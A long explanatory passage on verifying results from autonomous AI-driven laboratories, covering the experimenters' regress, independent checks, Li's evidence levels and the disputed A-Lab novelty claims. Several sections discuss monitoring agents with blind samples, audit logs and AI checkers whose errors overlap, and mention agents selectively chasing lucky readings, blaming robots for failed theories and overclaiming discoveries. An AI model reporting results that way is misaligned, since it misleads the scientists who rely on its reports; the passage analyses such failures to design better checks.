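Collins's main example is the search for gravitational waves, faint disturbances in gravity predicted by Einstein's theory. In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber reported that a large aluminium bar picked up about seven signals a day, far more than theories of the universe allowed. Six other experiments found nothing. Either Weber's detector was producing false signals or the others were missing real ones, and nobody could say which detectors worked without first deciding whether the waves were there. In *Detecting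 Gravitational Radiation*, a summary of Collins's account, Feiten notes that Weber criticised all six experiments and that Weber's own critics found fault with five of them. The scientists Collins interviewed admitted to weighing the experimenters' reputations, personalities and even nationalities. Collins concluded that the evidence alone did not end the dispute and that a forceful paper by one critic was decisive.

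Some experiments escape the regress easily. *Two Kinds of Case Study and a New Agreement* (Franklin and Collins, 2016) quotes Collins on a type of laser that was hard to build but whose success nobody could dispute, because a working one could vaporise concrete. The argument has little force against an autonomous laboratory with an equally obvious measure of success.

The palladium case is harder. An instrument with a detection limit of 100 parts per billion was good enough only if smaller amounts of palladium could not drive the reaction. A chemist who believed that the reaction had just run without palladium no longer had the most obvious reason to suspect that such small amounts could drive it. The *Guideline for Analysis and Prevention of Contamination Catalysis* notes that chemists have run many palladium-catalysed reactions efficiently with parts per billion to parts per million of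 the metal. The ACS GCI Pharmaceutical Roundtable's *Use of base metals in Suzuki coupling* warns that residue on the equipment can be enough.

### Franklin's reply

Allan Franklin, who studies the history and philosophy of physics, answered Collins in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (1999). *Experiment in Physics* (1998), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the strategies that Franklin thinks scientists can use to test an instrument without first settling the disputed result.

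One way to check an experimental result is to calibrate the instrument. Before trusting a new spectrometer, which measures the colours of light that a substance gives off or absorbs, a physicist can test whether it reproduces hydrogen's well-known series of lines. The physicist can also look for an effect that should be there. If the sample sits in oil, for example, the oil's spectrum should appear on top of the sample's. Scientists can also check a result with an independent instrument. Biologists see the same pattern of dots in cells through microscopes that work on different physical principles, and it would be an extraordinary coincidence if they all produced the same false pattern.

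Weber's critics fed pulses of known energy into their detectors and detected them, while Weber's method of analysis missed such pulses. They exchanged data and programs, and when they tried Weber's method on their own data, they still found no gravitational waves. They also found that a programming error had created some of Weber's signals, and that Weber had reported simultaneous signals in two detectors from data recorded four hours apart. So the physicists had good reasons to reject Weber's claim, whatever else influenced them.

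Collins replies that calibration assumes the test signal acts like the real one. The critics used electrical pulses, and one researcher objected that a push at one end of a bar is not equivalent to a gravitational wave acting on the whole bar. In *Paper 3*, Collins maintains that Weber could have held out longer by refusing the test, though he denies ever having called the critics irrational. Franklin and Collins now agree that accepting a scientific result has a social component, and differ mainly over historical method and what particular scientists intended.

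Franklin seems to have the stronger argument about Weber. A critic can always question whether a calibration signal resembles the real one, but once several different checks agree, the critic needs a reason for the doubt. Franklin's argument also helps supporters of autonomous laboratories, since robots could perform most of these checks. In the palladium case, they could add a known trace of the metal to a clean sample to see whether the instrument detects it, then repeat the reaction with ultrapure ingredients.

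But no fixed combination of Franklin's strategies guarantees a correct result, and scientists must choose which to use. They must also decide whether a test sample is similar enough to the unknown one, which data to include, and when to stop looking for errors. It is easy to get that last decision wrong. When Einstein and de Haas measured a magnetic property of the electron, they stopped looking for errors once their value matched their theory. Others later measured a different value. An agent that checks its equipment only after a disappointing result would make the same mistake, and critics say the A-Lab accepted some of its successes too readily.

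On this account, people must still decide how much checking a conclusion needs before anyone relies on it, but they don't need to inspect every reading. Making that decision is much less work, though it is harder to write down as a procedure.

### Novelty and importance

Novelty depends on what people already know, so even a perfectly accurate instrument could not measure it. A compound gives the same X-ray pattern whether or not another laboratory has already published it, but synthesizing it is not a discovery if one has. Six of Adam's hypotheses were likewise not new.

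The importance of a result depends on more than the measurement. The philosopher Robert Ackermann, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on experiment, imagined an instrument that reads 2 when exposed to some phenomenon. It will still read 2 after a change in theory, though scientists may no longer care. In the Suzuki experiments, a good yield would have been big news if the amine had been the catalyst, because chemists would like to do without palladium. Since there was palladium in the flask, the same yield was a routine result from a common reaction.

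People's judgements of what is important also determine what an instrument can record. One team of physicists had designed a detector to save an event only if it contained a muon, a heavier relative of the electron. The events that would have revealed a new kind of interaction, the weak neutral current, produce no muon, so the detector would have discarded them all, however much data it collected. The team changed the design after others had stressed how important the search was to theory.

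Zenil, Tegnér and colleagues (2026), in *The future of fundamental science led by generative closed-loop artificial intelligence*, describe a small cycle inside a larger one. In the small cycle, a system tests hypotheses about a given question. The larger cycle belongs to a whole field, and its questions come from human curiosity and human problems. Zenil and colleagues expect machines to take over the small cycles more readily because those are better defined.

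### Correct beliefs and wrong aims

Suppose a nursery school asks an agent for a bright blue paint. The agent predicts that a certain recipe will survive a hundred washes. Robots paint squares of cotton and wash them a hundred times, and the blue hardly fades. The agent's prediction was right, and the paint would suit a flag maker, but the nursery school wanted paint that washes out of children's clothes.

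The difference is easy to see if we write the agent's choice as a formula. It picks the recipe *a* with the highest expected value:

value of a = Σ p(w) × U(f(a, w))

Here p(w) and f(a, w) are the same probabilities and outcomes as before, U measures how good an outcome would be, and the sum is over all possible states of the world. Each wash makes the agent's p(w) more accurate. But U is high for permanent paint if the customer makes flags and low if the customer is a nursery, and the agent can't learn which U is right from more washes.

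An agent could learn U as it learns any other unknown, but it would need different evidence. The cotton comes out of the wash equally blue whoever ordered the paint, so the result gives the agent no correction signal for U. The agent would learn far more about U by asking the nursery.

Experiments still matter to such decisions. If a skin test showed that the paint causes a rash, the nursery would reject it, but that decision would depend on the nursery's concern for the children's skin as well as on the test result. Similarly, in more serious cases, a successful synthesis shows that a laboratory can make a substance but doesn't settle whether it should.

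The agent could also make the right paint in the wrong way. It might use up a pigment that a colleague had reserved, for example. The paint would be just as blue, and only the booking list or the colleague's annoyance would show that anything was wrong. Collins makes a similar distinction about human scientists. In a passage that Feiten quotes, he writes that they can offer the best available advice about the natural world but cannot relieve everyone else of political, legal and moral decisions.

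### What people do in supposedly closed loops

Zenil and colleagues, who include King, support much more automation, so their account of its present limits is more telling. They write that people still curate the data, choose the settings that control how a model learns, judge whether its output is interpretable, and decide what counts as a satisfactory explanation.

They also worry that the same AI may propose a hypothesis and then judge whether it succeeded. They suggest a second level of checking, by people or by other algorithms.

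But adding a person does not guarantee a better judgement. In one experiment, experienced radiologists read mammograms with the help of an AI system. When the system gave wrong suggestions, their accuracy fell from 82% to 45.5%. An agent's wrong conclusion may similarly mislead a reviewer who sees it before looking at the data.

People also take time. Zenil and colleagues write the time that a mixed team needs as

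T(team) = T(human) + T(machine) + C

where C is the time they spend coordinating, and ask when a team would be faster than either a person or a machine alone. If each T meant the time to do the whole job alone, the answer would be never, because the sum contains both. The formula works only if each T covers that member's share. For example, a machine might need ten days alone but only five if a scientist spends one day ruling out pointless experiments. With two days of coordination, the team would finish in eight.

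They expect scientists to rely increasingly on AI strategies they do not fully understand, and to trust those strategies because they work. They compare this to the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who adopted ideas from the program AlphaZero without, they argue, reconstructing the reasoning behind them. In King's College London's *AI could soon run science itself, researchers suggest* (2026), Zenil says people may have to choose between keeping science understandable to humans and letting machines take it beyond what people can understand. The University of Oxford's *Generative closed-loop AI* suggests that scientists may then spend their time deciding when to trust the machine and when to challenge it.

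The chess analogy makes judging by results seem a little safer than it is in science. A chess player can safely judge a strategy by its results because nobody disputes who won. The amine reaction also appeared to work, but the explanation for it was wrong. A chemist who trusted the explanation because the reaction appeared to work might have switched to a purer amine and watched the reaction stop. Success is a good reason to trust a recipe under the conditions in which somebody has tested it, but a much weaker reason to trust an explanation that other scientists will use to predict new cases.

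### Could machines do this judging too?

Neither Duhem's argument nor Collins's shows that the judge must be human. Duhem denied that a rule could locate the error, but language models learn from examples and can do so without a written rule. The lack of a rule also doesn't make every choice equally reasonable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Larry Laudan accuses writers who draw radical conclusions from Duhem of confusing a weak claim with a much stronger one. Ivanova, in a summary of *Duhem and Holism*, notes that philosophers have since proposed several strategies for locating the error. An agent could learn to apply them, and the agent that Möller and colleagues built has already caught a measurement failure during a campaign. Whether agents do this as reliably as good scientists is an empirical question.

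Some philosophers would object to full automation even if the agents passed. In an essay republished by Stuff, a philosopher at the University at Albany argues that science gets its authority from shared human goals and experience, and that full automation would make it a caricature of itself. The philosopher also objects that AI models do not learn directly from the world and depend on people to describe it. That is a fair description of a model trained only on existing datasets, but an agent that runs its own experiments gets some of its information from instruments. The argument about authority still applies to such an agent, though it concerns what we should call science, not whether the agent's beliefs are true.

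Novelty looks fairly easy to judge automatically, at least where the earlier work is in print, since an agent can search far more papers than a reviewer can read. Importance looks harder. A model could learn to predict which results a field will value, but its predictions would have to be checked against what people in that field came to value. Zenil and colleagues themselves say that the fullest automation of discovery should include validation and refereeing.

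Aims are the hardest part to hand over. A program could enforce a list of forbidden substances, refuse an experiment that exceeds its budget, or ask the nursery what kind of paint it wants, but in each case it would be applying a decision people had made or asking them to make one. Zenil and colleagues leave open who should decide which fields are safe for unsupervised exploration and who should answer for the discoveries. People don't have to make these decisions separately for each experiment. In the Toronto dye campaign, a researcher approved the limits once, before the agent began.

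## The case for independent machine checks in place of reviewers

Some researchers agree that raw experimental results can't keep an agent's beliefs accurate by themselves, but they would build the missing checks into the laboratory rather than have people inspect every result. People would design the checks and audit them occasionally, and machines would run them every time.

Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) come close to this position in *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science*, a plan for the field from Oak Ridge National Laboratory. They observe that AI systems now produce candidate discoveries faster than anyone can verify them. Because an agent can reason correctly from a mistaken picture of the world, they want laboratories to check its most consequential actions against "independent measurements that the agent does not control". They would still let people override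 the system, so they don't propose removing human judgement altogether.

### Six checks and the errors they catch

The simplest check is a control. In the laboratory that is trying to make a new oxide, the robots could also make a well-known oxide with every batch as a positive control, a run that should succeed. If the diffractometer doesn't find the known oxide, something is wrong with the furnace, the powders or the instrument, and the agent shouldn't count that batch's failures against its hypotheses. A negative control is a run that should fail, such as a measurement of an empty sample holder. It reveals contamination and background signals.

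A control can mislead if it changes more than its designer realises. In the amine version of the Suzuki reaction, the obvious negative control, leaving out the amine, would also have removed the palladium that came in with it. The reaction would probably have failed, just as the false theory that the amine was the catalyst predicted. To tell whether the amine or the palladium was responsible, a chemist would have needed a sample of the amine that had never been exposed to palladium.

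An agent usually knows which runs are controls and may interpret them differently from the rest. Blind samples avoid this problem. A person or a separate program adds samples of known content under ordinary labels and compares the agent's conclusions with the right answers, which the agent never sees. This can expose analysis software that tends to find whatever the agent was trying to make. It takes a fair number of samples, because software that wrongly reports the target in 10% of cases has a 35% chance of passing ten blind samples that lack the target, and a 4% chance of passing thirty. The samples must also be difficult enough, because an agent that correctly reports nothing in an empty holder may still confuse the target with a by-product that has similar peaks.

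The laboratory can also measure the same sample with a second physical method whose errors have different causes. Chemists call such methods orthogonal. For example, X-ray diffraction may fail to distinguish two compounds that have nearly the same crystal structure but contain different elements. An instrument that identifies elements would distinguish them. It could not distinguish two arrangements of the same elements, but diffraction often can.

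Another laboratory can repeat the whole experiment. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* that instruments drift and chemicals vary between lots. If a furnace runs 30 °C hotter than its display shows, every repeat in that furnace will have the same fault, but a furnace elsewhere probably won't. Replication is less useful if the second laboratory shares the first one's materials, software or assumptions. The amine reaction, for example, also worked for the group that made polymers with it.

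Complete records help people and programs find where an error began and which later results depend on it, though they don't detect errors by themselves. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) argues for keeping them because one false observation can distort many later decisions. In *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) designed a log that records the time of each event and links it to the event that caused it. The log includes actions that the safety software refused, so an auditor can tell whether the agent made a bad proposal, the software blocked a proposal, or a machine failed to carry one out. This would help when an agent blames a robot for the failure of its own theory.

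If the furnace's clock runs two minutes fast, such a log may appear to show a robot removing a sample before the heating had finished. Zhang and colleagues therefore also record the differences between clocks. They had written a first version of the control software by October 2026 but had not yet tested the full design on laboratory hardware.

A complete log also makes selective reporting easier to spot. In the dye experiment, for example, it would show the agent's repeated attempts at a lucky reading.

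Finally, a separate AI system can try to explain the data without the claimed discovery. It would receive the recipe and the raw measurements but not the agent's conclusion, and look for a by-product, a contaminant or a known compound that could have produced the readings. In terms of Bayes' rule, it adds candidate worlds that the agent had left out. If one of them predicts the readings as well as the discovery does, the laboratory should run an experiment for which the two explanations predict different results. In the Suzuki case, a good critic would have suggested traces of palladium, and an instrument could then have tested the amine for them. The other five checks are much less likely to help when nobody has thought of the right explanation.

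### What a second test adds

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 candidate compounds, of which 100 are real. A test detects 95% of the real ones but also passes 10% of the false ones. It passes 95 real candidates and 90 false ones, so only about 51% of the candidates that pass are real.

The laboratory gives those 185 candidates a second test with the same error rates. If the two tests make their errors independently, about 90 real candidates and 9 false ones pass both, so 91% of the survivors are real. If the tests err on exactly the same samples, all 185 pass again and the second test adds nothing. If their errors overlap only partly, the result falls between these two.

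| Tests passed | Real | False | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test only | 95 | 90 | 51% |
| Both, with independent errors | 90 | 9 | 91% |
| Both, when half of the first test's false positives also pass the second | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| Both, with identical errors | 95 | 90 | 51% |

The general rule is easiest to write in odds, the number of real candidates for each false one:

odds after both tests = (95 / 90) × (s / c)

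Here *s* is the chance that a real candidate passes the second test given that it passed the first, and *c* is the same chance for a false candidate. If the two tests' errors are independent, s/c is 0.95/0.10, so passing the second test multiplies the odds that a candidate is real by 9.5. If their errors are identical, both chances are 1 and the odds don't change. We can't get *c* from the error rate that a manufacturer or developer quotes for the second test, because *c* depends on which samples the first test gets wrong.

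Requiring two passes means the laboratory misses about 10 of the 100 real compounds instead of 5, but only 185 candidates need the second test. Chen and colleagues say that laboratories in their field normally screen candidates with cheap tests and confirm the best with expensive ones.

The result also depends on how many of the agent's candidates are real. If only 10 of the 1,000 were real, about 9 real and 10 false ones would pass both independent tests, so fewer than half of those that passed would be real. An agent that tries bolder ideas therefore needs more checking to reach the same reliability.

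Researchers can run more checks when each test takes minutes. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (2026) contrasts mathematics, where a program can verify many candidate solutions with little time or expense, with biomedicine, where every test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. The review describes a future in which scientists choose which experiments to pursue and AI keeps a record linking each result to the hypothesis behind it. This role for AI is more modest than replacing reviewers, which seems reasonable in a field where a second independent test might take months.

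### When one AI system checks another

The calculation is a reason to be careful with AI checkers. A laboratory might ask one copy of a language model to interpret an X-ray pattern and another copy to review the interpretation. Both copies learned from the same text, so if that text never mentioned a certain by-product, neither is likely to think of it. Telling the reviewer to be sceptical may make it check more carefully, but won't supply the missing fact.

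A model from another company should be more independent, but perhaps only slightly, since developers train on much of the same public text. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues note that most working agents rely on a small set of commercial models, which limits the choice of checkers.

Two quite different models can also make the same mistake if they use the same data. For example, if a robot swaps two sample labels, both models will analyse the wrong sample. A checker that reads only the agent's summary is even worse, because it has no access to anything the agent left out.

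Li counts independence from the system that generated a claim as one of seven aspects of the evidence for it, but doesn't estimate how often AI checkers share errors. A laboratory could measure this with blind samples. In an invented example, the agent and the checker each wrongly accept 20 of 200 samples that look as if they might contain the target but don't. If their errors were independent, we would expect them to share only about two. If they share 12, *c* is 12/20, or 60%. If both systems still accept 95% of real compounds, independently of each other, only 63% of the survivors in the earlier example would be real, not 91%. Someone who knew only that each system wrongly accepted 10% of the samples would have badly overestimated what the checker added.

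An AI checker whose errors overlap heavily with the agent's can still be useful if the laboratory uses it to suggest experiments rather than to judge conclusions. If the checker proposes measuring palladium in the amine, the result doesn't depend on what the checker learned in training. The checker only has to suggest something the agent missed, and even an occasional success may justify running it.

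### A robot chemist that requires two methods to agree

The mobile robot that searched for better photocatalysts had one instrument and one number to maximise. Its successor at the University of Liverpool works on chemistry with many possible products. In *Autonomous mobile robots for exploratory synthetic chemistry*, Dai, Vijayakrishnan and colleagues (2024) describe how mobile robots carry samples from an automated synthesiser to two instruments, and a program uses the results to decide which reactions to continue.

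One of the instruments is a mass spectrometer, as in the Toronto dye campaign. The other uses nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which places the sample in a strong magnetic field and records radio signals from its hydrogen atoms. Each hydrogen atom's signal depends on the atoms around it, so two molecules that contain the same atoms in different arrangements usually have different NMR spectra, even though their mass is the same. But the signals from a complicated mixture can overlap so much that they become unreadable.

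In one experiment, the robots mixed small molecules that assemble themselves around metal ions, sometimes into hollow cages. They tried all 18 combinations of three pyridine compounds, three amines and two metals. To pass the NMR test, a sample had to show about as many peaks as the starting materials combined, but in different places, which suggests a single symmetrical product. To pass the mass test, it had to match one of 110 structures that the researchers had worked out beforehand. Because the instrument measures mass relative to electric charge, and the structures could carry different charges, there were 1,110 possible readings and a chance match was quite likely. The program therefore required at least two different readings that fitted the same structure.

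Each test produced false positives when used alone. Only two of the 18 combinations passed both tests. One formed a known cage and the other a spiral-shaped structure called a helicate. The program had the synthesiser repeat each reaction six times before testing which other molecules the products could hold. This automatic check was stricter than ordinary practice. In the *Peer Review File*, which reproduces the journal's exchange with its referees, the team remarks that human chemists almost never do so many repeats.

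The second instrument matters because repeating a reaction can't reveal that it reliably makes the wrong molecule. But we don't know how much the instrument added. One referee asked for the numbers of true and false positives from each method alone and from the two together. The team pointed to its supplement, which has comments on every reaction, but did not tabulate the numbers. It also cited several samples that passed the mass test and failed the NMR test. This shows that the two methods disagree on some samples, but the published exchange doesn't give the value of *c*.

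Requiring both tests to agree can also discard something new. Sample 9 passed the NMR test but matched none of the listed masses. The system saves data even from failed reactions, so the chemists could go back to this one. They think some kind of assembly formed, but they could not grow crystals good enough to identify it.

The system's most instructive mistake came in another experiment, on drug-like molecules. In the early steps, the program again required products to pass both the NMR and mass tests. Five of six reactions passed, and the robots repeated them on a larger scale and used the products in further reactions. The final products had such crowded NMR spectra that the researchers set the program to check only their mass. One of these products passed even though part of the molecule had formed an extra ring. Forming the ring rearranged the atoms without adding or removing any, so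 the mass still matched that of the intended product. A chemist noticed the problem in the NMR data after the team had purified the product, and X-ray diffraction confirmed it.

A machine could perhaps have caught this error by purifying the sample, measuring it in a stronger magnet and comparing the result with a predicted spectrum. But the people who wrote the rules had dropped the NMR test at the stage where it turned out to matter. If machines take over the routine checking, human auditors will most need to find mistakes in the design of the checks.

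People also chose the chemistry and set the conditions for passing. One referee objected that users would have to write new rules for each kind of reaction, and the team replied that one set of rules covers a whole type of problem. Another complained that trained undergraduates could have made the same decisions with a checklist. That is rather encouraging for anyone who wants to automate review, since a machine can follow a checklist too.

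*Digitizing chemical discovery with a Bayesian explorer for interpreting reactivity data* describes a robot that combines measurements differently. It analyses reactions by NMR, mass spectrometry and liquid chromatography, and interprets the results as probabilities. In principle, strong evidence from one instrument can then make up for weak evidence from another. But the program needs a good estimate of how correlated the instruments' errors are, or it will be overconfident whenever the instruments agree.

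Some newer designs let the software decline to answer. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues describe an agent that fits crystal structures to X-ray patterns. Its scoring rules reward credible fits, and it flags patterns outside its competence instead of forcing a fit. In Zhang and colleagues' design, an agent with low confidence may only take readings, switch to a safe fallback or ask a person to confirm its plan. The log counts these refusals separately from machine failures. People would then see mainly the difficult cases, but only if the software can recognise them. The program that accepted the extra ring, for example, had no basis for flagging it, because the mass was right.

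### Matching the claim to the evidence

That program's measurement was correct. The flask did contain something of the expected mass, and the mistake was to treat this as proof that it contained the intended molecule. Li proposes that AI systems should check for this kind of gap before they report a result. In Li's terms, evidence *E* "licenses" a claim *C* if

support(E, C) ≥ requirement(C)

Li calls any shortfall in support epistemic debt. A system can clear the debt by running more experiments or by making a weaker or narrower claim. Support has several dimensions, including how direct the test was, whether others can reproduce it and what negative results exist, so a large effect doesn't automatically make up for a checker that lacks independence.

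Li sorts claims into seven levels. For the new oxide, they might look like this:

| Level | Claim about the oxide | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The agent proposed that it could exist | Plausibility and consistency with the literature |
| L1 | Calculations suggest that it is stable | Tests of the calculations against other methods |
| L2 | This laboratory's results indicate that it formed | A controlled experiment with suitable statistics |
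| L3 | Independent results also indicate that it formed | Data from another laboratory or an independent dataset |
| L4 | A particular mechanism makes it form | Experiments that interfere with the mechanism, and negative controls |
| L5 | The same principle works for a range of oxides | Replication under many conditions, with stated limits |
| L6 | It is suitable for use in batteries | Evidence of safety, performance and practicality |

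Li thinks that much of the evidence from AI science systems is at levels L1 to L3, while public descriptions often suggest L4 to L6. A program could reduce this overstatement by blocking the phrase "the mechanism is" unless someone has run the experiments for L4.

The levels don't always come in this order. A battery company could show that the oxide is safe and works well without knowing how it forms. Li accepts that each field would have to adapt the scheme. The scheme also has no level for novelty, which can be hard to check. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues mention an AI model that designed a material which critics considered to have the same structure as one known for decades. The older material was in the model's training data.

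People would still have to decide how much evidence each claim requires. The agent shouldn't grade its own evidence, for the same reason that it shouldn't control the second measurement. A grader that reads only individual sentences could miss an exaggeration. "The robots made ten of the target compounds" may be accurate, but under the title "AI discovers ten new materials" it implies that nobody had made them before. Li therefore wants the check to include titles, abstracts and press releases. The proposal is conceptual so far, and Li hasn't tested whether it would make a working laboratory's claims more accurate.

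Ferreira da Silva and colleagues apply a similar principle to an agent's freedom to act. They would base that freedom on the cost, risk and reversibility of each action, and extend it only as auditable evidence of reliability builds up. Under this rule, the oxide laboratory might let its agent choose the next furnace temperature from the first day, but require several months of good results on blind samples before the agent could announce a new compound without a chemist's approval.

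## Whether the measurement shows what the agent takes it to show

In November 2023, the builders of Berkeley's A-Lab reported that in 17 days it had made 41 new compounds from a list of 58. Within months, chemists at Princeton and University College London reviewed its X-ray patterns and concluded that it had made no new compounds. They disputed the interpretation of the patterns and did not claim that the diffractometer was faulty.

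The builders' paper, since corrected, is *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023). The critique is *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024). To follow their disagreement, readers need to know a little about what X-rays can and can't reveal.

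### What an X-ray pattern can show

A crystal consists of a small block of atoms, the unit cell, repeated many times in every direction. The atoms therefore lie in evenly spaced layers. X-rays that bounce off neighbouring layers travel slightly different distances, and they reinforce one another only at angles where the difference is a whole number of wavelengths. In the simplest case, Bragg's law gives the angle:

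λ = 2d sin θ

Here λ is the wavelength, d is the distance between the layers, and θ is the angle between the beam and the layers. Diffractometers report 2θ, the angle through which the beam turns. A powder contains a huge number of tiny crystals facing every way, so some always face the right way for each set of layers. The result is a graph with a series of peaks.

The positions of the peaks in an X-ray diffraction pattern depend on the size and shape of the unit cell. Their heights depend on which atoms are where, because atoms with more electrons scatter X-rays more strongly. Tin has 50 electrons and antimony has 51, so a crystal gives almost the same pattern if the two swap places. Compounds with the same arrangement of atoms and similar unit cells can be just as hard to tell apart, and in a mixture the peaks of one compound may hide those of another.

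Chemists often interpret these patterns by Rietveld refinement. A person or a program first lists the crystal structures that might be in the sample. Software calculates the pattern that a mixture of them would give. It then adjusts the size of each unit cell, the amount of each compound, the widths of the peaks and the background until the calculated pattern is as close as possible to the measured one. The final amounts give the percentage of each compound by weight, which is the kind of score that the A-Lab uses. A common measure of the remaining mismatch is

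R_wp = √[ Σ wᵢ (measuredᵢ − calculatedᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ measuredᵢ² ]

where i runs over all the angles and wᵢ gives more weight to the more precise readings.

Refinement tests only the structures on the list. If the real compound isn't on it, the software will find the best fit it can among the wrong ones. Leeman and colleagues warn that no value of R_wp can show by itself that a structure is even roughly right. Slightly wrong peak shapes can raise R_wp as much as a peak that the structure doesn't explain, but the unexplained peak is a much more serious problem. Before anyone claims a new compound, Leeman and colleagues want its structure to fit the data better than those of the known compounds that could plausibly be present, including leftover starting powder.

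### How the A-Lab decided that it had succeeded

The A-Lab's targets came from the Materials Project, a public database of compounds whose properties researchers have calculated. For each target, software trained on published syntheses proposed up to five recipes. Robots mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground the product and scanned it for eight minutes.

A neural network then identified the compounds in the pattern. Its training set contained 200 simulated patterns each for the target and for known compounds of the same elements, with distortions like those real samples produce. The network analysed each measured pattern 100 times, with a random half of some of its connections switched off each time. The most frequent answer became the result, and the share of runs that gave it became the confidence. These runs are not independent evidence, because they all come from one network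 with one training set.

A second program checked the answer by Rietveld refinement. It was trained by reinforcement learning to choose which quantities to adjust, and when, to reduce the mismatch with the measured pattern. This was a different analysis of the same X-ray data, so it could not recover anything the measurement had missed.

If the target compound made up more than half of the sample, the A-Lab recorded a success and stopped working on that compound. Otherwise it tried another recipe. Leeman and colleagues call this threshold anomalous, because chemists normally try to make a new material very pure before claiming it. Elemental analysis of a mixture gives only its average composition, which may not match any compound in it.

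The rule also makes false successes harder to catch than false failures, because the laboratory runs more experiments after a reported failure, and may discover the mistake, but stops after a reported success. The A-Lab tried 353 recipes for 57 targets, or about six each. Suppose, for illustration, that the software wrongly reported success in 5% of failed attempts, independently each time. For a target that the laboratory could not make, there would then be a 26% chance of at least one false success in six attempts.

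People also did some of the analysis. When the automatic refinement gave a poor fit, they examined the pattern by hand, and this step later became one of the points in dispute.

### What the critics found

In the original paper, 36 samples counted as full successes because more than half of the material was the target. People had helped to make two of these. Another seven samples contained less of the target, bringing the total to 43. Leeman and colleagues found at least one of four problems in 35 of the 36 full successes. Many had more than one problem, so the counts in the table add up to more than 36.

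| Problem | Samples affected, out of 36 | An example |
|---|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits very poorly | 18 | Ba₂ZrSnO₆ |
| The builders fitted a structure other than the predicted one | 8 | Mg₃NiO₄ |
| Nothing shows that the atoms have the predicted order | 24 | Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃ |
| Chemists had already reported the compound | 3 | MnAgO₂ |

The third problem concerns disorder in crystals. In an ordered crystal, each kind of metal atom has its own positions, while in a disordered one, two kinds share the same positions at random. The Materials Project lists only ordered crystals, because its calculations can't put three-quarters of one atom and a quarter of another in the same place. Chemists had often already made a disordered version of a predicted crystal, but the predictions didn't include it.

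The criticism is stronger for some samples than for others. For Ba₂ZrSnO₆, the diffraction pattern itself was evidence against the A-Lab's conclusion. The published fit left several clear peaks unexplained, while Leeman and colleagues accounted for all the obvious peaks with two of the starting powders and two known compounds.

With Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃, the ordered and disordered versions have almost identical patterns, for the reason given above. Chemists had described the disordered version in the 1980s, and the critics concluded that the A-Lab had probably made that one, since nothing in the data required a new one. That is a sensible rule for deciding what to claim, but it doesn't establish which version the A-Lab made.

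In another case, the A-Lab's scans started at 10 degrees, but the predicted order in MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄ should produce a peak at 9.3 degrees. Repeating the experiment with the same settings would never have shown whether the prediction was right.

Leeman and colleagues accepted that the A-Lab had made three of its 58 targets (5%) as predicted. Other chemists had reported all three between 2021 and 2023. But Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs, without the instrument settings, which limits their own fits. They did not present their alternatives as final.

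### The case of Mg₃NiO₄

In magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, metal atoms alternate with oxygen atoms in the same structure as table salt. The two metals can share the metal positions in any proportion, forming what chemists call a solid solution. The Materials Project instead predicted an ordered crystal, in which nickel and magnesium have separate positions.

The ordered crystal should have a peak that the solid solution lacks. It comes from layers one full unit cell apart, which is 4.20311 ångströms in the A-Lab's sample (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). Most laboratory instruments use X-rays from copper, with a wavelength of 1.5406 ångströms. Bragg's law then gives

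sin θ = 1.5406 / (2 × 4.20311) = 0.183, so 2θ = 21.1°

Another layer lies halfway between each pair of these layers, and at this angle the X-rays it scatters are exactly out of step with theirs. In the ordered crystal, half the metal atoms in every second layer are nickel, while the layers in between contain only magnesium. Nickel scatters X-rays more strongly than magnesium, so the waves don't cancel completely and a peak remains. In the solid solution, every layer has the same average mixture, so the waves cancel and there is no peak. The A-Lab's pattern has no peak near 21.1 degrees.

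The size of the unit cell also fits the solid solution. Vegard's law is a rule of thumb that the cell of a mixture lies proportionally between those of its ingredients. If x is the share of magnesium among the metal atoms, then

cell size = x × 4.214 + (1 − x) × 4.1718

where the two numbers are the cell sizes of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide. A cell of 4.20311 ångströms gives x = 0.74, and the recipe contained 0.75. This agreement wouldn't exclude the ordered crystal by itself, because a crystal with the same composition might have a cell of much the same size. The missing peak is the stronger evidence.

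The A-Lab's builders and their critics seem to have agreed on what the powder was, but not on whether it counted as the target. The structure file the builders published for it has magnesium and nickel sharing the same positions. They had decided to count a disordered version of a target as a success if it kept the same basic structure and composition. The critics reject this because order can change an oxide's magnetic, electrical and catalytic properties.

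The robots failed to make this sample on their own. It formed only after people reground the product and heated it to a higher temperature. A second target, Y₃Ga₃In₂O₁₂, formed in the same way. The A-Lab's failures were therefore weak evidence that nobody could make these compounds, since its software had no option to regrind.

### What the correction settled

In their 2026 *Author Correction*, the A-Lab's builders, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, acknowledged that readers could misunderstand their claims of novelty. By "new" they had meant new to the platform, not necessarily new to science. They also removed Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈ from the 41 reported successes because it had been in the training data by mistake. They then re-analysed the patterns by hand, upholding 36 of the remaining 40 identifications and calling the other four inconclusive. Referees reviewed this re-analysis.

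These 36 compounds are not the same 36 that Leeman and colleagues examined, and the matching totals are a coincidence. Leeman and colleagues counted every sample that the original paper classed as more than half target, including the two that people helped to make. The correction leaves out those two but includes samples with less of the target.

The critics were largely right about novelty. The phrase "novel materials" in the paper's title is now "inorganic materials". According to the corrected text, chemists had already reported the same or closely related compositions for many of the targets. Making a compound that is new only to the platform is not a discovery, though it can still be a fair test of whether the software can plan a recipe it hasn't seen. The PubMed Central copy still has a one-line summary crediting the A-Lab with 41 novel compounds.

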